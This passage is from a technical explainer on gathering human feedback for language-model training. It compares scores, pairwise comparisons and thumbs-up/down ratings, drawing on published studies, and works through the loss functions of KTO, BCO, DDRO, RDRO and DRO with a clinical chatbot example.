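Less noisy judgements don't necessarily make comparisons more accurate than scores, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues analysed how accurately the quality of d items can be estimated from n judgements. With scores, the average squared error is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the random error in a score. With comparisons, the error is dσ²/n, using the variance for comparisons, multiplied by a factor known only to lie between two bounds. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so which format is better depends on the noise in each, not on the number of judgements. However, the bounds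 are at least 400,000-fold apart, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out at what noise levels comparisons become the better choice. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both formats on items with known answers.

The researchers also estimated the true values from five workers at a time. For city distances, the squared error was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling, scores had a slightly lower error than comparisons (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between groups of workers. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks analysed this way.

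This argument is stronger against thumbs-up/down ratings than against scores. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, like a comparison, but it still depends on how strict the rater is.

### The same experts in both formats

Expert judgments of quality are very different from crowdworkers' guesses about distance. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three genres. The specialists scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and colour. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities.

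The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their rankings was 0.795 when the rankings were built from comparisons and 0.697 when they were built from scores. All five gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs when comparing, and on 29% when the researchers derived the verdicts from scores. The specialists had studied reference paintings for each score level, but their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of that spread may reflect differences between the genres.

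All the scoring took about 7 hours and all the comparing about 108, mainly because there were so many pairs. One specialist's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated 0.86 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. Three specialists' scores took about an hour and a half in total and correlated 0.91 with the ranking from the full panel's scores. The two correlations are only roughly comparable because the panel rankings differ, and a test with a model's judgements suggested that fewer pairs would have done nearly as well. Still, the results suggest that combining several quick ratings can make up for the noise in each.

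Zhao and colleagues also needed the scores to give the ranking a scale, because comparisons can show that one painting is better than another but not whether either is good. When the researchers removed the scores that set the scale, the results of two methods for estimating quality from comparisons differed by an average of 0.282 points, up from 0.157.

The benefit may also come more from seeing two items together than from choosing between them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

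| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors barely improved agreement, though it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Seeing both translations together made error marking much more consistent. In Chinese-to-English translation, when two translations shared an error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. An expert rating two responses to the same prompt should therefore probably see them together.

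### When ratings and rankings conflict

If both formats measured the same thing, they would usually favour the same response. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot responses. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs, with ties allowed. The formats conflicted on 59.4% of pairs. They also conflicted on 58% of 42,000 pairs when GPT-3.5 did both jobs. (The paper's introduction has the two figures the wrong way round.)

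Most conflicts between the two formats in the human data involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs and the same winner in 27.3%, so when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Ratings and comparisons agreed poorly. They matched on 40.6% of pairs, when about 33% would have matched by chance given how often each group chose each verdict, which is a kappa of roughly 0.11. Because different people did each job, some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. That can't explain GPT-3.5's conflicts, since the same model did both jobs. The format also changed what people noticed. In one example, the people comparing preferred a dense response to a dull one, while the people scoring penalised the dense response for ignoring the instructions.

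Ties also cause much of the disagreement among people using the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

Ties also waste training data. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for them, so Bansal and colleagues discarded tied pairs before fitting their reward model. People had judged 31% of the pairs to be ties.

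High agreement may only mean that the pairs were easy to judge. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95% agreement among eight people, partly because the two items in many pairs differed widely in quality. ClinAlign's physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs, but the lower figure doesn't mean they were worse judges.

### Sensitivity to style

Comparisons are useful because they are sensitive to differences between answers, but they can also magnify differences that should not affect the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers, both by comparing them and by scoring each one. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of verdicts from comparisons and 9% of those from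 scores.

Scores may look robust merely because they are coarse. When two answers were equally good by design, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, so scoring produced fewer verdicts that could be reversed. But another test suggests that coarseness isn't the full explanation. Tripathi and colleagues made one answer break some of the prompt's three formatting instructions, then made it sound assertive. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores.

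Later work with model judges found similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges' average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the judges picked winners when comparing the answers, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes a speech judge that gave louder and quieter recordings the same score but preferred the louder one in 59% of comparisons. The comparisons revealed a bias that the scores did not, which is useful for auditing the judge but harmful when training on its verdicts.

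People may be less easily swayed by length. In Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, so there is no sign that people preferred longer responses.

### Rating whole clinical answers or single sentences

The reliability of ratings can also depend on what the rater has to judge. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions. Each of the 100 questions had one answer by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by the open model Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer on whether it was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. They rated either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences, one at a time.

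The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that assumes every rating is equally likely by chance. The figures for sentence ratings depend on whether the researchers compared the ratings of single sentences or combined them into an overall judgment of the answer.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
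| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A physician can use medical knowledge to check whether a single sentence is correct, but needs the whole answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant. Risks were hard to judge in either format because the physician has to notice what is missing. The high agreement figures for correctness need some caution because nearly all the sentences were correct, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for the agreement that this produces.

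Rating a whole answer took about four minutes, and rating six sentences took nearly eight. Rating three sentences gave almost the same results as rating six and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

Raters also seemed to favour longer answers when they judged each answer as a whole. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when judged whole but 0.99 when judged sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. A thumbs up is a whole-answer rating, so people may also give it more readily to longer answers.

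Bologna and colleagues did not test comparisons. Comparing might help most when an answer omits a risk, because a physician who has just read the ibuprofen answer with a warning will easily notice that the other answer has none.

### Comparing answers to different questions

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) used a format between comparing and rating, in which people saw responses to two different prompts and said which one better answered its own prompt. With this format, a developer can build comparisons from logs that hold only one response per prompt.

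People can compare responses to different prompts, though this is harder than comparing responses to the same prompt. For summaries of Reddit posts, agreement between people fell from 69% with the same prompt to 62% with different ones. For general dialogue, it fell only from 70.1% to 68.8%. People and GPT-3.5 still picked a winner in 71% of pairs in which both responses had won their original same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost. When a previous winner met a previous loser, the previous loser won 19% of the time and tied 28%. "Rejected" therefore often means only that a response faced a strong rival. A developer who relabels every rejected response as bad will mislabel some good ones.

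Ordinary DPO cannot use these comparisons, because β log Z(x) differs between prompts and no longer cancels. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) instead uses the probability of the prompt and response together:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(x₁, y₁) / π₀(x₁, y₁)] − β log [π(x₂, y₂) / π₀(x₂, y₂)] )

Here y₁, the response to prompt x₁, is the preferred one. Each joint log-ratio is the sum of the response's usual log-ratio and a log-ratio for the prompt. If the policy could solve the corresponding objective exactly, β times the prompt's log-ratio would equal β log Z(x) minus a constant shared by all prompts. The prompt term thus supplies the missing baseline, and the shared constant cancels. When both prompts are the same, the prompt terms also cancel, and the loss becomes DPO's.

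The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GPT-3.5's comparisons and had GPT-3.5 judge the results against reference answers. JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue, but JPO had learned from both kinds of comparison, about twice as many in total as DPO. When JPO was trained on the same total number as DPO, half of each kind, its win rate on summaries was still 4.2 points higher.

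JPO suits short prompts better than long medical records, because comparing responses across prompts requires the expert to understand two cases. Such a comparison takes 2c + 2v + d. For the oncologist who needs 40 minutes per patient, that is 87 minutes, against 47 for comparing two proposals for one patient. Some comparisons across prompts also make little sense, such as Bansal and colleagues' example of a response about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

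### When no set of scores fits the comparisons

Even accurate comparisons may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose physicians prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives every answer the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. More comparisons won't remove that 20-point error. Such cycles seem uncommon among experts. Zhao and colleagues found them in 0.1–4.5% of triples, depending on the specialist.

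Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*: training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend partly on which comparisons someone chose to collect. If physicians in the example compared A and B far more often than the other pairs, the fitted rewards would put A above B.

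In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The extra error came from preferences that no set of rewards could represent.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A physician's edit of a draft breaks this condition because the revision depends on the draft. Treating drafts and revisions as preference pairs may therefore give a poor fit even when every edit is an improvement.

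A reward model's accuracy also depends on which differences between responses its training pairs cover. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback pairs was right 82% of the time. Two models trained on datasets that emphasise safety were right only 74–75% of the time, although they separated good from bad responses by wide margins. Their training pairs covered too few of the differences that mattered in the test.

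### From better labels to a better model

Most of these studies measure agreement rather than accuracy. Physicians who all favour longer answers will agree with one another, and a model trained on their labels will learn to pad its answers. Random errors are less serious because they tend to average out over many labels, so a developer may be able to offset noisy ratings by collecting more of them. A developer cannot use agreement figures alone to tell shared bias from good judgement, or to work out how many extra ratings would be enough.

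*Peering Through Preferences* tests this more directly. It trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the score-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people scored the responses one at a time instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one, so the latter's lead of about six points disappeared.

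## Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down: KTO and BCO

Two methods from 2024, KTO (Ethayarajh et al., February) and BCO (Jung et al., April), train a policy directly on thumbs up and thumbs down, even though these labels are noisy. Both apply DPO's implicit reward to single responses. KTO is derived from a psychological theory of gains and losses and BCO from the mathematics of classification, but their formulas are similar.

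### The value function behind KTO

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979, describes how people judge uncertain outcomes such as gambles. In this theory, the value of an outcome z depends on how far it lies above or below a reference point z₀. In 1992 they asked people to put a price on monetary gambles and fitted this function to the answers:

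v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

A gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a gain of $200 a value of about 106, which is less than double, an effect called diminishing sensitivity. A loss of $100 has a value of about −129, so it hurts more than twice as much as the same gain pleases, an effect called loss aversion. Both constants are medians, and individuals vary.

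Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced this function with the logistic function σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic function is also steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions, but it is symmetric, so it does not represent loss aversion. KTO instead weights desirable responses by λ_D and undesirable ones by λ_U, both of which equal 1 by default.

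The weights are only a loose substitute for loss aversion, which in prospect theory puts extra weight on outcomes below the reference point. In KTO the weight depends on the label, so a liked response gets the weight λ_D even while its log-ratio is below the baseline. With the default settings, KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity but drops loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive text quality. Prospect theory is therefore better read as the inspiration for KTO than as evidence that the method works.

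### The KTO loss

Let ρ be the log-ratio of a response. Its value is

v = λ_D · σ(β(ρ − z₀)) if the response is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − ρ)) if it is undesirable

and the loss is the average of λ − v over all the rated responses, where λ is the weight for the response's label. Training therefore raises the log-ratios of liked responses and lowers those of disliked ones.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose one patient presses thumbs up on answer A, the warning, and another presses thumbs down on answer B. The log-ratios are still 4 and −2, β is 0.1, and the baseline z₀ is 1. Answer A's log-ratio is 3 above the baseline and answer B's is 3 below it, so both answers have a value of σ(0.3), about 0.574, and each adds 0.426 to the total loss. When training began, the log-ratios and the baseline were all zero, and each value was 0.5.

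In theory, KTO's reference point z₀ is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which is KL(π ‖ π₀). DPO has the same form, but its reference point is the log-ratio of the single rejected response.

An exact baseline of this kind would solve the problem of the missing term. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a response is its true reward minus β log Z(x). The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is their average true reward minus the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

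β(ρ − z₀) = r(x, y) − average reward of the policy's responses to x

The partition function cancels, as it does in DPO, but only if each prompt has its own baseline. In the earlier example, the optimal policy's z₀ would be about 0.1 for a prompt where people liked 90% of the reference model's answers, and 4.6 for one where they liked 1%.

The baseline z₀ also keeps the policy from gaining by raising the log-ratios of all its responses to a kind of prompt, because doing so raises z₀ too. To make progress, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the liked responses from the others. However, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it calculates each update, so the baseline has this effect only when it is recalculated at the next step.

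### A baseline from mismatched answers

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from responses already in the training batch, pairing each one with the wrong prompt.

Suppose a batch contains the ibuprofen question, a question about opening hours and a request to renew a prescription, each with its answer. KTO pairs the ibuprofen question with the opening-hours answer, the opening-hours question with the renewal answer, and the renewal request with the ibuprofen answer. It then computes the log-ratio of each answer given its new prompt. If the log-ratios are 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the baseline for the whole batch is their average, 1. If the average is negative, KTO sets the baseline to zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

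The correctly matched answers would be a poor sample because they are in the dataset only because somebody found them good or bad, and their log-ratios tend to be extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is biased, but reply that human reference points are biased too, since people give too much weight to what they have judged recently.

That reply doesn't remove the practical difficulty. If a patient asks about ibuprofen, the policy's likelihood of answering with opening hours shows little about how good its usual ibuprofen answers are. And because the whole batch shares one baseline, a prompt that needs a baseline of 0.1 and one that needs 4.6 may both get 1. Richemond and colleagues designed DRO to address this objection.

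The estimate is unnecessary if the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same responses that KTO will treat as desirable. The estimate then quickly approaches zero, so a developer can set it to zero and save the computation. Otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping it.

### Weighting unequal numbers of likes and dislikes

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of likes and dislikes. If n_D responses are desirable and n_U undesirable, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

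(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

Suppose a clinic has 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples. With λ_U = 1, the fraction is λ_D / 10, so λ_D should be between 10 and 15. If the clinic has 1,000 desirable and 100 undesirable examples instead, it can keep λ_D at 1 and set λ_U between 6.7 and 10.

The range comes from experiments rather than a derivation, and the weighted ratio that worked best was 4 to 3 on one mixture of datasets and 1 to 1 on another. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing toxic language. A clinic's chatbot could well be such a case.

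The weights also affect which answers training makes more likely. Suppose many patients rate the same answer and a share q of them like it. The likes push its probability up in proportion to λ_D · q, and the dislikes push it down in proportion to λ_U · (1 − q). With equal weights, the answer becomes more likely if more than half the patients like it. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, it becomes more likely if more than one in eleven (about 9%) do.

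In the clinic's data, 9% is also the overall share of likes, so the weights act as a second baseline that compares each answer with the dataset's average approval. Like the first baseline, it is the same for every prompt. An answer that 10% of patients like would therefore gain probability, even if the other 90% disliked it because it was dangerous. Each mistaken thumbs up also counts as much as ten to fifteen thumbs down, so a developer with few likes has good reason to check them.

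### Why KTO ignores extreme examples

With u = β(ρ − z₀), the strength of the push that a rated response exerts on the policy is

λ · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u))

KTO raises an answer's log-ratio after every thumbs up and lowers it after every thumbs down. The baseline affects only how strongly. This differs from the update implied by the algebra of the optimal policy. For example, if people would like 90% of the reference model's answers, a log-ratio of 4 for answer A is too high and should fall, but KTO still raises it after a thumbs up.

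KTO pushes hardest on a response at the baseline and very little on one far from it in either direction. This is sensible when the policy has already learned the example. But KTO also does little to correct the policy when a liked response has become very unlikely or a disliked one very likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the push tends to zero in both directions, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded.

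They see a benefit in this, because an example this hard to fit may have the wrong label. For instance, a patient may have pressed thumbs down on answer A when they meant to press thumbs up. If hundreds of other ratings have trained the policy to favour answers like A, then A's log-ratio will be far above the baseline, and the mistaken rating will have little effect.

KTO can also ignore a correct but unusual rating. Suppose hundreds of patients like brisk, reassuring answers about painkillers, and one pharmacist presses thumbs down on a reassuring answer that overlooks a rare interaction. The loss function treats the pharmacist's rating the same way as an accidental thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Both changes also increase the influence of mislabelled examples.

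At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, and examples with the same weight influence the policy equally. An example's log-ratio becomes extreme in the direction opposite to its rating only when the rest of the data pulls the policy that way. KTO therefore filters out ratings that conflict with the bulk of the data, whether or not they are wrong.

### When people contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compare KTO and DPO on contradictory preferences. Their theorem concerns one prompt with only two possible responses, a and b. A majority share p of judges prefers a, and the remaining 1 − p prefers b. The optimal DPO policy then satisfies

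π(a) / π(b) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π₀(a) / π₀(b)

If the reference model favours b strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy still gives b more often than a, even though the majority prefers a. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, about 58, so this happens only if the reference model is more than 58 times as likely to give b as a. With β = 0.5, the ratio only has to exceed 2.25.

KTO treats each preference as a like for one response and a dislike for the other. If λ_D = λ_U and the baseline stays fixed during the update, a KTO update always raises the probability of the majority's answer, a, relative to the other answer, b. The 2024 conference version of the paper, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, included a stronger theorem, which stated that the optimal KTO policy would give only the majority's answer. The theorem in the current version describes only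 the direction of an update.

Whether this is an advantage depends on the reference model. DPO is working as designed, because the penalised objective balances the judges' preferences against the reference model, and a 60–40 split is weak evidence. KTO corrects the reference model more reliably if it wrongly favours b, but DPO is safer if the reference model is right and 60% of patients are wrong about ibuprofen. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They recommend DPO for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when there is more of either.

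### BCO as a bound on the DPO loss

BCO treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs up. The predicted probability is σ of the implicit reward, and training minimises binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. Let a be the implicit reward of a liked response and b that of a disliked one. Their combined cross-entropy is

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

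Jung and colleagues prove that this always exceeds the DPO loss for the same two responses, −log σ(a − b). The proof needs only the identity 1/σ(z) = 1 + exp(−z). For the cross-entropy,

1 / [σ(a) · σ(−b)] = (1 + exp(−a)) · (1 + exp(b)) = 1 + exp(−a) + exp(b) + exp(b − a)

and for DPO,

1 / σ(a − b) = 1 + exp(b − a)

The first expression is larger by exp(−a) + exp(b), which is always positive. Taking logarithms of both gives the result.

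In the ibuprofen example, a is 0.4 and b is −0.2. The cross-entropy is 0.513 + 0.598 = 1.111, and the DPO loss is 0.437. They differ this much because the extra terms, exp(−0.4) and exp(−0.2), add up to 1.489.

Subtracting a baseline δ from both implicit rewards narrows the difference. The subtraction doesn't change a − b, so the DPO loss stays the same, but the extra terms become exp(−(a − δ)) and exp(b − δ). Their product is exp(b − a) for any δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The terms are equal when δ is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Jung and colleagues call this the reward shift.

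In the example δ is 0.1, both terms are exp(−0.3), and the bound falls from 1.111 to 1.109. The improvement is small because the midpoint was already close to zero, and it is larger when both rewards have drifted in the same direction. If both log-ratios fall by 5, to −1 and −7, the bound without a shift rises to 1.148, while the shifted bound remains 1.109.

The shift therefore allows likelihood displacement, as DPO does. In real data, where no pairs exist, BCO sets the shift to the midpoint of the two classes' average rewards, smoothed over recent batches, so the loss may not penalize a decline in both averages.

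The theorem is also weaker than it may sound. The DPO loss is 0.693 before training, so a bound of 1.109 does not guarantee that the loss has improved, though in the example it has. The shifted bound drops below 0.693 only when the gap between the rewards exceeds 1.76, or 17.6 between the log-ratios for β = 0.1. The proof shows that the cross-entropy and DPO objectives are compatible, but not that they lead to the same policy.

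### How the two methods differ

BCO's δ of 0.1 corresponds to a log-ratio baseline of 1, the same baseline assumed for KTO in the example. The strength of the push still differs because BCO minimises −log σ while KTO minimises 1 − σ, and the logarithm removes one of the two factors in that strength. The table shows the strength for a liked response with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, leaving out the common factor β.

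| Log-ratio minus baseline | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −30 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 (answer A) | 0.244 | 0.426 |
| 30 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Log-ratios can get this large because they add up over a whole response. If the policy makes each word of a 200-word answer 20% less likely, the log-ratio is about −45. KTO then gives almost no weight to a thumbs up on that answer, while BCO gives it nearly the maximum. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equitably, though it gives the most weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong. It would therefore give heavy weight to both the pharmacist's objection and the accidental click.

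The methods also respond differently to divided opinion. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that many alignment methods implicitly estimate how far apart the distributions of preferred and less-preferred data are. KTO corresponds to total variation distance, for which the best classifier gives all-or-nothing verdicts, while BCO corresponds to Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the best classifier gives graded probabilities.

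Suppose 55% of patients like one answer and 95% like another, and likes and dislikes are weighted equally. KTO pushes both answers up, with no target at which to stop. BCO's loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a like matches the actual share, which puts the implicit reward 0.2 above the baseline for the first answer and 2.9 above it for the second. BCO therefore distinguishes a narrow majority from near-unanimity, if enough people rate the same or similar answers.

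Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO for never letting its baseline fall below zero. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's responses, equals −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. They argue that a baseline held at zero or above anchors the average reward and so keeps the policy too close to the reference model. KTO's baseline is meant to estimate the average reward over the policy's own responses, which can't be negative. The criticism therefore applies best to logged feedback, where users rated responses written by an earlier version of the model.

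Unequal numbers of likes and dislikes can also skew BCO's baseline. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes standard BCO as averaging over both classes in each batch, which pulls the baseline towards the larger class. If one liked response scores 0.4 and ten disliked ones score −0.2, the pooled average is −0.15, although the midpoint between the classes is 0.1. Keeping a running average for each class and using their midpoint as the baseline prevents this drift.

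### When likes and dislikes come from different topics

The bound on the DPO loss applies to a liked and a disliked response to the same prompt. When responses are rated separately, the bound still holds on average if the prompts for liked and disliked responses follow the same distribution, but they often don't. In the first version of their paper, Jung and colleagues took GPT-3.5's answers from a public dataset and counted only those with a helpfulness score of 5 as liked. Likes and dislikes were fairly balanced for chat questions, but question-answering tasks had far fewer likes.

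A classifier can reduce its loss by recognising the topic. If patients mostly praise answers about opening hours and complain about answers on drug interactions, training will raise the probability of nearly every logged answer about opening hours and lower the probability of nearly every logged answer about drug interactions. The policy will learn little about which answer to a drug interaction question is better.

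The first version of BCO corrected for this by giving each disliked example a weight that depends on its prompt:

weight(x) = P(liked | x) / P(disliked | x)

To estimate these probabilities, Jung and colleagues converted each prompt into numbers with a small text-embedding model and trained eight simple classifiers to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating was a like. Suppose a clinic has 100 likes, 80 about opening hours and 20 about drug interactions, and 100 dislikes, 20 about opening hours and 80 about drug interactions. Each dislike about opening hours gets a weight of 80/20 = 4, and each dislike about drug interactions gets a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. The 20 dislikes about opening hours then count as 80 and the 80 about drug interactions count as 20, so the dislikes have the same mix of topics as the likes.

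The formula assumes equal numbers of likes and dislikes. In general, the right weight is

[P(liked | x) / P(disliked | x)] · [number of dislikes / number of likes]

If the data has ten dislikes for each like, leaving out the second factor makes all the weights ten times too small. BCO averages each class separately, so the dislikes would then have only a tenth of their proper influence. A developer can easily put the factor back.

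A lack of overlap is harder to repair. If nobody complains about answers on opening hours, there are no complaints to weight up, so no formula can make the topics match. If a topic has only a few complaints, each gets a large weight, and a single odd rating can have a big effect.

In a clinic, the correction may also weaken useful feedback. Patients may complain about interaction answers because the chatbot handles them badly, and the weights cut the influence of those complaints to a quarter. In July 2025, Jung and colleagues published a later version of the paper that leaves out the reweighting and defines BCO as cross-entropy with the reward shift, so two developers who say they use BCO may be using different methods.

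### Fitting the distribution of liked responses

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object that KTO learns people's true preferences only if prospect theory describes them correctly. Their method, DDRO, makes no assumption about how people form judgements. It aims to reproduce the distribution of liked responses, and they prove that the policy converges to this distribution as the number of ratings grows.

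The proof assumes that liked and disliked responses come from the same distribution of prompts, that the reference model's responses are a mixture of the two, and that the share of responses people like is the same for every prompt. A clinic's chatbot is unlikely to satisfy the last assumption.

DDRO is also unstable in practice, because its loss depends on a ratio of probabilities that can grow without limit. As Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, the adjustment that makes DDRO trainable also invalidates its guarantee. Their variant, RDRO, uses a ratio that cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the assumed share of liked responses. For a log-ratio ρ, the loss is

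(1 + α) · log(1 + exp(ρ)) − ρ for a liked response

(1 − α) · log(1 + exp(ρ)) for a disliked response

If people like a share α of the reference model's responses, a policy that gives only those responses, in the same proportions, must make each of them 1/α times as likely as the reference model does. RDRO therefore raises the probability of a liked response until it reaches 1/α times its reference probability, and lowers it if it is above that limit.

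KTO and BCO lack this behaviour. Answer A is about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. If people like 90% of the reference model's answers, the limit on this ratio is 1.1, and a thumbs up on A correctly makes it less likely. If they like only 1%, the limit is 100, and the same thumbs up correctly makes A more likely.

However, RDRO can get them right only if α is right, and it uses a single α for all prompts. The missing baseline is now the share of answers that people would like, which a log with one rating per prompt does not show.

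### What a thumbs up stands for

None of these proofs depends on why someone gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose most patients like answer B because they want to take the ibuprofen, and dislike answer A because of its warning. BCO's loss is then an upper bound on the DPO loss for a pair in which B is the preferred answer, and KTO's update raises B relative to A. DDRO and RDRO converge to the distribution of answers like B. With more of these ratings, all four methods more reliably train the model to give patients the dangerous answer. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this limit by defining "true human preference" as only the distribution of responses that an annotator labelled as preferred.

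Many of the labels in the original experiments were also converted from other kinds of feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly split preference pairs, labeling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They describe this assumption as naive, and it mislabels some good responses. Jung and colleagues converted helpfulness scores in one dataset by counting a 4 as a thumbs up and anything from 3 down as a thumbs down, so a fairly helpful answer got the same label as a useless one.

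One kind of wrong label has a partial remedy. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* trains a model to write like a particular person, using that person's texts as likes and other people's texts as dislikes. Many of the other texts are fine, so it treats them as a mixture of good and bad examples and subtracts the estimated contribution of the good ones:

corrected loss for dislikes = [loss on the dislikes − s · loss on the likes, treated as dislikes] / (1 − s)

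Here s is the share of good examples among the dislikes, and the method sets the result to zero if it is negative. A clinic could try the same correction if patients sometimes press thumbs down on an accurate answer because they dislike the news. A physician would need to check a sample of disliked answers to estimate s, and the correction would work only if the wrongly disliked answers resembled the liked ones. It would not correct for patients who like answer B, because the formula treats every thumbs up as correct.

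## Learning from scores, unlabelled answers and a few pairs

KTO makes an answer more likely after every thumbs up, even if people would have liked almost any answer to the question. Knowing when to stop raising the answer's probability requires the prompt's baseline, β log Z(x), which cannot be inferred from a single rating. Richemond and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict that baseline from the prompt.

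### A baseline learned for each prompt

For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a response equals its true reward minus β log Z(x). DRO treats this equation as a regression problem. Let V(x) be the estimated baseline for prompt x and ρ the log-ratio of a response. The loss is the average, over all the rated responses, of

½ · [r(x, y) − V(x) − βρ]²

The reward r can be any number, so DRO can learn from a score between 1 and 5 as well as from a thumbs up (1) or a thumbs down (0).

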